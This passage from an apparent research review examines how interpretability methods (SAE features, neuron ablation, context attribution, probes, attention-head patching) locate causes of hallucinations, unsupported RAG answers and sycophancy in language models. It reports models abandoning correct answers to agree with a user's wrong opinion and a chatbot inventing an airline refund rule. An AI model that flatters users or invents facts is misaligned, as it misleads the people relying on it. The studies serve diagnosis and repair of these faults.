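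Besides topic, a feature that predicts wrong answers may be tracking the layout of the prompt or, on a multiple-choice test, the position of an option. If a model picks option A too often, any feature that correlates with choosing A will predict errors, even if it doesn't cause them. A feature may also reflect general uncertainty, which tends to accompany errors because both can result from not knowing the answer.

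### Features that promote the wrong answer

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) relied on more than correlation. They first looked for the layers of Gemma-2-9B where the SAE features for false answers differed most from the average for true ones. The difference grew about 20-fold between layers 23 and 35. Within those layers, they ranked features by direct logit attribution, which measures a feature's direct contribution to the gap between the logits of the wrong and right tokens. They kept the top 100 of 131,072 features and trained a classifier on them.

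The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and 0.80 on trivia questions from a dataset it was not trained on. Random sets of 100 features from the same layers reached 0.76 and 0.68, though an appendix lists 0.62 instead of 0.68. Some of the chosen features look like specific bugs. One feature's ten strongest activations were all on false answers, and in every example shown, the model gave the year as 1993. Another was active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein.

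*HalluSAE* calls these features "mechanistically responsible" for the errors. Direct logit attribution gives this some support, because a feature that points towards the wrong token adds to that token's score. But later layers can offset this increase, and it may be too small to decide the answer. The paper reports only how well the features detect errors, and leaves changing them in the running model to future work.

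### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did change the parts they found. They studied single neurons in the MLP layers of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled ten answers per trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured each neuron's contribution on the words that gave the answer:

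contribution = size of the neuron's addition to the layer's output / size of the layer's whole output

The researchers trained a classifier to find the neurons that best predicted errors, using an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Fewer than 0.1% of neurons kept a positive weight, and they called these H-neurons. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong trivia answers, classifiers using H-neurons were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. H-neurons also predicted errors better than random neurons on questions about invented things in five of the models, but in Llama-3.1-8B their accuracy was only 43%, worse than guessing.

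Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Increasing the activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and help with harmful requests. So the neurons influence behaviour, including some that counts as hallucination. But the tests measured compliance and didn't check whether turning the neurons down corrects the kind of trivia error used to find them. The researchers consider simple suppression or amplification insufficient for effective control.

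Two later studies directly tested the effect on right and wrong answers. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the selection in six fields, including law, science and computer code. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity lowered it by 0.06. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. They conclude that H-neurons are markers of errors, but that adjusting them is not an effective way to change the error rate.

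A marker is enough for flagging doubtful answers, but these markers worked poorly outside the field where the researchers found them. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.78 within a field and 0.56 between fields. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained on errors about security flaws in code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, meaning it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two fields use conflicting pathways. But both tasks ask for one of two verdicts, so neurons that simply track one verdict would also produce this result if that verdict were usually wrong in the first task and usually right in the second.

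Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that nine of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B were enough to predict trivia errors with an AUROC of 0.81. If those neurons caused the errors, switching them off should have raised the model's accuracy, but it fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. The researchers take the drop as confirmation that the nine neurons have a causal effect. That is fair, but switching them off increased errors instead of reducing them, and the researchers did not rule out general damage to the model.

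They also question whether the selection identifies particular neurons. When two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons the method selected across three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it left out, and none of the 22 appeared in all three sets.

The strongest evidence that individual neurons cause errors comes from false citations. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write references from memory and looked for separate neurons linked to errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs, the codes that identify papers. To make the selection less arbitrary, they used a penalty that copes better with correlated neurons, repeated the selection on 20 random subsamples and kept only neurons chosen in more than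 60% of them. Switching off the 224 title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the 78 author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%, whereas switching off random neurons lowered both.

These gains are fragile because each test covered at most 100 references, so an improvement of 6 points means about six references. Year accuracy fell by 2 points when the researchers switched off the year neurons, and venue accuracy fell by 6 when they switched off the venue neurons. Author accuracy also reached 23.7% when they quadrupled the activity of the DOI neurons, which have no obvious connection to authors' names. Swings of this size may therefore be mostly noise.

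Quadrupling the title neurons had a much larger effect, cutting title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. This looks more like general damage to the model's recall than a specific fault in how it writes titles.

### Screening out the artifacts

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the rival explanations before testing any feature. They used the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects including common sense, popular misconceptions, medicine and fact-checking. They presented the questions in three prompt templates and four answer orders, including the original. For every version of a question, they measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. The margin is positive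 when the model answers correctly. SAE features at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.569 for features in the text of the question.

The researchers then checked each feature for four artifacts:

- **Option letter:** does its activity depend on which letter is correct, for the same question and template?
- **Prompt template:** does it depend on the template, for the same question and answer order?
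- **Answer order:** does it change when the same answers appear in a different order?
- **Topic and text:** does it follow the subject, the length of the text or similar properties?

Each of the four checks gives the feature a percentile among all the features tested in that setting, and the highest of the four is its artifact risk. A feature with percentiles of 0.30, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.20 has a risk of 0.85 and fails, because the cut-off is 0.80. If the four percentiles were unrelated, about 59% of features would fail (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59), even if they barely depended on format or topic. Failing is therefore a reason to suspect that a feature only tracks an artifact, but it doesn't prove it.

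The main pool contained 81,304 feature units, where a unit is one feature in one SAE. Only 2,205 passed the artifact test and the other requirements, such as predicting errors in at least two datasets. The researchers took the 300 with the best predictive record and used direct logit attribution to reduce them to 55. They drew a second pool from the text of the correct option and the strongest wrong one, which requires knowing the answer beforehand. This gave another 22 units.

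### What happened when they edited the features

Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one feature at a time, on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They set the feature to zero, to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. As a control, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were also active on the test questions. The percentages in the table are shares of the answers that were wrong before the edit, or of those that were right.

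| Place edited | Features | Edits | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 16 (0.170%) | 17 (0.145%) | 0.158 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 1 (0.013%) | 9 (0.119%) | 0.135 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 19 (0.209%) | 19 (0.172%) | 0.216 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 7 (0.111%) | 4 (0.056%) | 0.159 |
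| End of prompt | Selected | 2,500 | 2 (0.159%) | 9 (0.723%) | 0.154 |
| End of prompt | Random | 9,950 | 18 (0.347%) | 22 (0.462%) | 0.237 |

In the question and options together, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average, versus 0.146 for random features. They corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, versus 0.058% for random features. Variation between features would not easily explain either difference. But the selected features also made 36 right answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones. At the end of the prompt, random features moved the margin more than the selected ones did.

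Even the selected features' advantage in corrections shrinks when each combination of a feature and a prompt is counted once. The table lists each combination five times, once for each type of edit. The selected features' 35 corrections came from 14 of 8,256 combinations (0.17%), while the random features' 8 corrections came from 8 of 5,709 (0.14%). So the selected features corrected wrong answers in only a slightly larger share of combinations, but where they did, several of the five edits tended to work.

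The selected features may have moved the margin more partly because of the size of the edits and the kind of prompt. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, the selected features still had a clear advantage in the options, but not in the question or in the two combined.

The direction of the effect was also unreliable. The selected features' average push was close to zero, +0.002 in the question and −0.005 in the options, because pushes towards and away from the right answer nearly cancelled out. Changing the template or the order of the answers could reverse a feature's effect, and the selected features were not clearly more consistent than random ones. Turning a feature down might therefore help with one version of a question but not another. Raising a feature by larger amounts steadily strengthened its effect in only about half of the cases. The 22 units from the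 second pool did no better, correcting 6 answers and breaking 14.

Flips were rare partly because the models were confident in their mistakes. On average across the datasets, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 41.4% of the test prompts wrongly. It gave the wrong letter a probability of at least 70% on 39.3% of the prompts, or about 95% of its errors. In those cases the right letter has a probability of at most 30%, so the log-probability gap in favour of the wrong letter is at least ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. An average push of 0.187 cannot close that gap, even in the right direction. These features can therefore be causes of the model's preference but still be too weak to decide its answers.

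### HalluSAE under the same tests

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE to their models and datasets. Their classifier used 711 feature units, and 679 of them (95.5%) failed the artifact test in every setting where the classifier used them. The strict cut-off might explain a failure rate of only 59%. The classifier's AUROC was 0.775, but classifiers built from random active features reached 0.761, a much smaller difference than the original study reported. In these multiple-choice tests, nearly any large set of active features held information about errors.

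The HalluSAE features strongly influenced the output. Editing them at the end of the prompt moved the margin by 1.76 on average, over ten times as much as editing the selected features there. That is enough to close many gaps, yet 3,650 edits corrected 5 answers and broke 9. The typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected and random ones. A feature active that often probably does something general, such as preparing the model to write a letter, rather than storing one particular mistake.

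Still, a feature that fails the artifact test can cause errors. For example, a feature that always favours option A will produce wrong answers whenever another option is correct. An engineer would want to know about this, but it is a fault in how the model chooses letters, so removing it would not stop the model from inventing a biography in open-ended text.

### Could the cause be spread over many features?

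Editing features one at a time can miss a cause they share. Suppose a wrong answer leads by 2 units and twenty features each add 0.2 to its lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 1.8, so each looks unimportant, but removing eleven would change the answer. Self-repair, where other parts of the network compensate for a change, would make a shared cause even harder to detect. Vaddi and Vaddi suspect that the tendency to hallucinate is spread over many neurons and that the few they edited contribute only a little to it.

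Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested two small models, at two layers each, and larger models may behave differently. Their version of HalluSAE used those same layers instead of searching for the most relevant ones, as the original did, so its failure doesn't show that the original features in Gemma-2-9B would fail too. They also studied only multiple-choice errors, so their results may not apply when a model writes freely.

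The citation experiment comes closest to testing for a shared cause, since Chen, Quan and colleagues switched off 30 to 224 neurons together in a much larger model. Its results were more encouraging, but too few and too inconsistent to settle the question. A better test would edit a whole group of features at once, compare the effect with that of same-sized edits to equally active random groups, and count the answers the edit breaks as well as those it corrects. HalluSAE's original 100 features would be a good place to start. If they cause the errors in Gemma-2-9B, switching them all off should make the model give the right year instead of "1993".

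## Can attribution tell whether an answer came from the supplied text?

A customer who had to fly to a funeral asked Air Canada's chatbot whether they could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The chatbot said yes, within 90 days. No such rule existed, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) argue in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that knowing where the answer came from would have let the airline check it against the official policy.

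Companies often try to prevent such errors with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model can still contradict the documents or add something they don't support. But the engineer then has a known source to check, unlike with Holmen's invented biography. A model's training data is too large to read through, but an engineer can read a two-page policy, see whether it supports the answer, change a sentence and ask again. Researchers call input attribution in this setting "context attribution". It usually scores whole sentences or passages instead of single words.

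### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a document states that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and a user asks where the Space Needle is. The model can copy "Seattle" from the document or recall it from its weights, and the answer looks the same either way. The answers differ only when the two sources disagree. For example, if an airline shortens a deadline from 90 days to 30, a model that has been recalling the old policy will keep answering 90. Users could not have detected the problem from its earlier answers, because those were correct.

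The two routes seem to depend on largely different parts of the network. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the circuit behind each one, meaning the set of components that the model needs for it. To force copying, they changed the answer in a document to a similar but false one, such as New York for Seattle. To force recall, they replaced it with a dash. They then patched components' values from a run on an unrelated text into the original run:

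score = 1 − probability of the original answer after the swap

A score near 1 means that the swap destroyed the answer. In Phi-3, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, swapping about 10 attention heads together raised the score above 0.95 when the model was copying. Recall required swapping more than 30 heads to reach a relatively high score, and it depended more on MLP layers. The circuits for copying and recall overlapped little. But these tests separate the two processes, because a document with a dash in place of the answer leaves nothing to copy. In ordinary use the model can both copy and recall, and both may contribute to an answer.

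One head in the copying circuit attends strongly to the answer's location in the document. Basu and colleagues use its attention weights as an attribution, which requires no extra runs of the model. However, the head still attends strongly to the document's answer when the model is answering from memory. Its attention therefore shows that the model located the answer in the document, but not that it used it. The head is more useful for improving answers than for diagnosing their source, and adding its attributions to the prompt as a hint improved results on question-answering tests by up to 9%.

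### Removing passages

The deletion test for single words also works for whole passages. An engineer leaves one passage out and records how far the log-probability of the answer falls. A method called ContextCite instead removes random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula to the results:

predicted log-probability = constant + sum of the weights of the passages left in

The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, and each passage's final weight is its score. If the prediction is −1 with a passage and −4 without it, that passage's weight is 3.

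These methods are slow on long documents. *TracLLM* (2025) presents a faster search for the responsible passages and lists debugging among its uses, but *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM still takes hundreds of seconds per answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to estimate the leave-one-out scores of all passages at once.

A bigger problem is that removing a passage doesn't remove what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly says the function df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model already learned this in training, its answer hardly changes when the passage is removed, so the passage gets a score near zero, as an irrelevant one would.

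Researchers fine-tuned three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, had to separate the familiar passages from the new ones by the scores they assigned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet ContextCite scored up to 0.97 in a standard test of whether a method's scores predict the effect of other removals of text. Because that test also works by removing text, it does not detect this failure.

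The 52% does not quite show that the methods fail to identify the route. The labels record where a passage came from, and a model may use a familiar passage in the prompt as much as a new one. Trinh and colleagues also kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. Removing a new passage may therefore change the output as little as removing a familiar one, so there may be no difference for the scores to reflect.

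One passage can also substitute for another. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B gained as much accuracy from the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest as from all six. But removing those three eliminated only 44% of the gain, because the other passages supplied much of the same information.

An engineer can resolve some of this ambiguity by reading the document. A passage that plainly states the answer is relevant, so if removing it doesn't change the output, either another passage repeats the fact or the model learned it in training. Removing every passage that states the fact would show which. The engineer can also change the fact. If the edited policy gives 45 days and the model answers 45, that answer came from the policy. But a model that detects a conflict might handle the altered document differently from the original, so this test is good evidence but not proof of how the model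 reached its first answer.

### Following influence through the model's own words

Models often write out intermediate steps, and a later sentence may depend on the document only through an earlier one. Most context attribution methods miss this because they add up the prompt's direct influence on each part of the answer and discard the influence of the model's own earlier words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces a framework called CAGE that includes this influence. CAGE's graphs connect pieces of text rather than the network's internal features.

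CAGE can use any attribution method to score how much each sentence influenced each later one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each output sentence sum to 1. It then adds up direct and indirect influence the way Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune their feature graphs.

Suppose a model reads a price list, writes "The fare is $200 and the tax is $50", and then writes "The total is $250". The last sentence gets 80% of its influence from the sentence before it and 20% from the user's question. That earlier sentence got 45% from each of two lines in the price list and 10% from the question. Each line therefore contributes 0.8 × 0.45 = 36% of the influence on the last sentence, and the question contributes 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 28%. A method that counted only direct influence would credit the question but neither line of the price list.

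Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE improves faithfulness by an average of "up to 40%", but the 40% comes from a different measure, called attribution coverage. They inserted "Unrelated sentence." among the sentences of maths problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. With sentence removal as the underlying method, CAGE raised coverage for Qwen3-4B from 0.19 to 0.44. In deletion tests, which do measure faithfulness, the average gain was 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. CAGE scored better in all 80 of these tests in the main results, so the improvement is consistent, but smaller than 40%. The coverage measure is also questionable, because it assumes that a model should draw about equally on every sentence of a problem.

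CAGE has a more basic limitation for finding the source of an unsupported claim. The shares it gives to parts of the prompt always add up to 100%, so it cannot credit the model's memory. If a model ignored the price list and recalled an old fare, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the words of the prompt. A large share for the question and a small one for the document would hint at recall, but the question also influences answers copied from the document. Setting negative scores to zero hides another useful sign, since a document that made a wrong answer less likely but didn't prevent it would appear to have had no influence.

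The same tracing can extend over a whole conversation, which matters for AI agents because their claims may depend on a tool's output from several turns earlier. In *Tokengeist* (2026), tracing ContextCite's scores back step by step worked better than scoring all the earlier text at once, on every measure and for all four models tested.

### Detecting reliance on memory

If the two routes use different parts of the network, a probe might tell them apart. Boer and colleagues trained probes on examples in which only one route was available. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and tested whether a model could name a person, place or other entity without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to copy it. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models,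 Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The best probes read the model's state at the end of the name and scored 0.95 to 0.96 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the two classes and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording only partly predicted the answer's source. A simpler probe that read the first word of the reply was also 94% to more than 99% accurate on two other datasets. But one of these datasets always supplied a passage with the answer and the other never supplied a passage, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a passage.

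Boer and colleagues tested that possibility by pairing questions that a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The simpler probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, its score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, close to guessing. Both probes evidently relied partly on whether the answer appeared in the prompt.

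This weakens the result for the case that matters most in RAG, where the document contains the answer and the model also knows it. The probe attributed 87% of these answers to the document, and Boer and colleagues conclude that the models preferred to copy. They may be right, but nobody knows whether the models copied the answers or recalled them, and a probe that partly detects matching words would give a similar figure.

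Models made more errors when they used the wrong source. Errors rose by up to about 70% when a model needed its memory but relied on an irrelevant passage, and by about 30% when it needed the passage but relied on memory. The 30% rise is surprisingly small if it is relative, as the paper's description implies. A model that relies on memory for a fact it doesn't have should nearly always be wrong, so its error rate when it used the passage would have to be about 1/1.3 = 77%. The grading may have been too strict, since it could reject "smaller" when the reference answer was "smaller houses", or the probe may have mislabelled many cases.

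Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, study the case where a model may have seen the supplied document in training. They run the model with and without the document and measure how its internal state changes:

shift at a layer = (state with the document − state without it) · a fixed direction for that layer

A classifier then uses the shifts from 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model. The main test used 250 short Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen, and half from after February 2018. Across nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Baselines that used only the probability the model assigned to the text reached 0.55 to 0.60. Probes on the complete internal states did better, at 0.93 to 0.99, but Yu and colleagues prefer the shifts because they show which layers carry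 the signal.

The classifier detects whether a document was probably in the training data, and Yu and colleagues say this doesn't establish which source an answer used. Even the narrower claim about training data is uncertain, because all nine models came out years after 2018 and could have seen many of the later passages too. The classifier's output may depend partly on the age of the text. Matching the two groups by topic changed the AUROC by less than 0.06, so the subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the result.

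The method failed on another collection, MIMIR, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues blame how MIMIR divides its texts, saying that whether a text was used in training is confounded with where it came from. This explanation is hard to accept because a difference in origin would normally make two groups easier to separate. The method also reached 0.84 to 0.97 on a collection of books that Yu and colleagues likewise describe as divided by domain.

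The study by Boer and colleagues comes closer to what an engineer needs than the other, because its labels record whether the model had to copy the answer from the supplied text or recall it. Neither study shows that a probe can tell which the model did when it could have done either. One could test this by applying the probe to ordinary RAG answers, then changing the relevant fact in each document and checking whether the answers labelled as copied change and those labelled as recalled stay the same.

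### Warnings that come too late

SAE features can also show that a model is departing from its document. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector called RAGLens from them. For each feature, it takes the highest activation anywhere in the answer. It keeps the 1,000 features that carry the most information about whether an answer is unsupported, and adds up a separate effect for each:

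risk score = constant + effect of feature 1 + effect of feature 2 + …

Because the effects are added together, an engineer can see which features and words raised the score. For answers by Llama-2-7B, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, a set of RAG answers checked by people, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method. With Llama-2-13B the lead was smaller, 0.90 to 0.85. RAGLens transferred unevenly between datasets. A Llama-2-7B detector trained on AggreFact, a set of summaries, scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth.

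RAGLens explains why the detector flagged an answer, not why the model wrote it. Xiong and colleagues also applied detectors built on one model to answers written by other models. The detectors usually judged these answers better than the model they were built on did when asked directly. A feature that activates when a model reads another model's mistake cannot have caused that mistake, so at least some of these features must recognise unsupported text, though they may also have other roles.

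When the source text is known, researchers can edit it to check what a feature responds to. In one example, an article said that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed from January 1, and a model's summary added the year 2021. A feature in Llama-3.1-8B for ungrounded numbers was highly active on the date. When Xiong and colleagues edited the article to say 2021, the activation dropped, and when they edited it to say 2023, it stayed high. The summary was the same each time, so the feature was responding to the mismatch with the article. Researchers can't run this test on a biography that a model invents without a source text.

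Another feature in the same model is active just before unsupported numbers, such as on the last word of "at the age of" when the source gives no age. The model still invented an age when the feature was turned off, writing "25" with it set to zero and "30" with it set to −20. Raising it to 20 made the model write "an unspecified age" instead. So the feature looks more like a warning that is normally too weak to change the answer than a cause of the invention, much as the Bielik models detected invented names but described them anyway.

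This evidence consists of two prompts. The second, where the release date is missing, is less clear because setting the feature to zero produced "in the future", which is not an invented date. Xiong and colleagues don't report what happens when they push the feature up and the source does give the age. If the model still writes "an unspecified age", this repair would remove correct details along with invented ones.

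Some warnings come too late to use in this way. A feature in Llama-2-13B for false opening hours typically becomes active on a word such as "Monday", when the model is already writing the false statement. Increasing its activation one word earlier changed the output, but the researchers knew where the error would occur. A live system would not know until the feature became active, and by then the wrong word would already be there. The gap between the error and the strongest activation also varies from case to case.

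Xiong and colleagues therefore use RAGLens mainly after the answer is complete. They asked Llama-2-7B to revise 450 of its answers, giving it either a general warning that the answer contained hallucinations or that warning plus a list of the suspicious words. The table shows the share of answers that still contained unsupported material, according to three AI judges and, for 45 of the answers, two people.

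| Judge | Original answers | After a general warning | After a warning with the suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Human annotators | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

Every judge found that listing the suspicious words helped more than the general warning, but the AI judges found a difference of only 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. By the human annotators' count, faulty answers fell from 32 to 28 with the general warning and to 25 with the list. The study did not include a list of randomly chosen words, which might also have prompted a more careful revision. The AI judges were instructed to check only whether the source supported everything in the answer, so a revision that left details out would count as an improvement.

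## Which parts of a model make it adopt a user's wrong opinion?

A user's opinion in the prompt can change a model's answer, as a retrieved document can. Factual sycophancy is easier to study than most invented facts because researchers can ask a question the model gets right, add one sentence with a wrong opinion, and look for what changes inside the network. Chen, Ying and colleagues did this in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four-option questions on science, medicine and engineering.

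Comparing runs with and without the user's opinion can't separate the parts of the network that carry the opinion from those that merely help write the answer. Suppose the right answer is (D) Helium, the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model switches from D to B. The two runs then differ both in whether the prompt contains an opinion and in which letter the model is about to write.

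### A third prompt

The researchers separated the two with a third version of each question:

- **Plain:** the question and its options, with no opinion. The model answers D.
- **Opinion:** the same text plus the user's wrong opinion. The model answers B.
- **Label-swapped:** no opinion, but helium now has the label B and hydrogen the label D. The model answers B, correctly.

They then patched internal states from the plain run into each of the other two and measured how much of the preference for D came back. If patching in a part's state restores D in both runs, that part helps retrieve whichever answer the model gives, but if it restores D only in the opinion run, the part carries something specific to the opinion.

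They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, still answered correctly after every swap of labels or texts, and answered incorrectly after at least one wrong opinion. For Llama, 32.8% of the questions that met the first two conditions also met the third. For each question, the results describe the model's response to whichever of three wrong opinions moved it most.

### The opinion arrives first

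The researchers first looked for the layer where the answer appears, using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. In the plain run, the right letter's probability was still 0.23 at layer 16, close to the 0.25 expected from a random guess among four options, and it rose sharply from layer 17. In the opinion run, the user's letter rose from the same layer.

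Patching gave the same result for the label-swapped run. Copying the state at the last token restored almost nothing before layer 17, then suddenly restored a lot. But in the opinion run, copying began to restore the original answer around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer. The logit lens did not show this because the opinion was not yet in a form the output matrix could turn into a letter.

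Next, the researchers patched individual attention heads. Heads from layer 17 onwards that mattered in the opinion run also tended to matter in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers call the strongest of these answer-retrieval heads. The correlation was only 0.26 for earlier heads, some of which mattered only in the opinion run. The ten strongest of those are the opinion heads. Probes on their output could read the user's answer but couldn't read the right answer well. Probes on the retrieval heads could read whichever answer the model was about to give.

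### Removing the opinion heads

Four attention heads accounted for most of the effect in Llama. The test used only questions that the model got wrong when the prompt included the user's opinion, so the sycophancy rate started at 100%. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with their outputs from the run without the opinion cut the rate to 13.5%.

Patching can't serve as a repair by itself because it needs a second run without the user's opinion, which ablation doesn't require. Setting a single opinion head's output to zero raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the prompt included the opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when it didn't. Ablating a few heads together removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy on prompts without the opinion.

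The signal is more spread out in the other two models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, patching ten heads reduced sycophancy from 100% to 18.6%. In Gemma-2-9B-it, patching ten heads reduced it to 23.0%, and patching twenty reduced it to 13.1%. Ablating one head helped by at most 16.0 points in Mistral and 17.8 in Gemma, much less than in Llama, and lowered plain accuracy by up to about 5 points in each.

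These results pass the second test of a debugging claim, since changing the named cause changes the failure. They are weaker evidence of a usable repair. The researchers ranked the heads by the effect of ablating each one, apparently on the same questions they used to test the ranking, so the combined result may somewhat overstate the effect. The experiment also tested only wrong opinions. If these heads carry the user's answer whether it is right or wrong, ablating them would also make the model ignore a user who correctly points out a mistake.

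### What the opinion heads carry

The heads don't seem to copy the letter "B". When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before. Eight of ten also recurred when the model wrote free-form answers to trivia questions, and when it first answered correctly and the user then objected and proposed another answer.

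Opinion heads may carry a pointer to the user's answer instead of the answer itself. To test this, Chen, Ying and colleagues moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. If the output encodes "hydrogen", it should make "hydrogen" more likely in any conversation, but if it encodes something like "the answer the user named", it should lose most of its effect when the user named something else. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of the effect of retrieval heads, which fits the pointer explanation.

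When the user objected without proposing an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user proposed one. Some of the new heads had the opposite effect when the user proposed an answer. After the objection, probes could read the model's original, correct answer from several of the new heads, so the researchers conclude that these heads suppress that answer. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from patching and probes, and they don't report ablating these heads to see whether the model then keeps its answer. The result held in Llama and Mistral, but Gemma changed its answer too rarely to test.

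This split fits Yao and colleagues' finding that only one of the two behaviours, deference to stated claims, is common before post-training. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. Post-training barely changed the retrieval heads' average effect (0.117 before, 0.118 after), but it raised the average effect of the chat model's ten strongest early heads from 0.051 to 0.116. Post-training therefore appears to have strengthened an existing response to stated opinions.

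### Does the model lose the right answer?

Other studies agree closely on where the answer changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, placed an opinion before each question and saw the answers diverge around layers 16 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, placed a hint after medical questions and found the change at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. Answer retrieval begins at the same layers in the experiment with three prompts. The studies disagree about what happens to the right answer.

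In the layer-by-layer results of Wang and colleagues, the model never develops a strong preference for the right answer when the user has stated an opinion. This is consistent with the opinion already being present when retrieval begins. The study's title suggests that the model finds the truth and then overrides it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results suggest otherwise.

They also swapped states between runs with and without the user's opinion, which cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the state largely determines the next word. Swapping states there mostly replaces one finished answer with another, so it can't show where the opinion took effect.

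Joswin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the hint replaces the right answer with the wrong one in the model's state. They trained probes on questions without a hint to read the letter of the right answer from that state, then applied them to questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. In Gemma, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

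The label-swapped prompt shows why this doesn't follow. When there is no hint and the model answers correctly, the right letter is also the letter it is about to write. A probe trained on such cases could learn to detect the upcoming letter instead of the right one. It would then output B whenever the model was about to write B, and would score far below chance on questions where the model followed the hint, whether or not the right answer was still represented elsewhere in the network.

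One of the study's examples suggests that a model can still have the relevant knowledge when it adopts a user's wrong opinion. A question about a diabetic patient asks for four urine values. Gemma works out that bicarbonate should be low, then chooses the physician's option, in which it is high.

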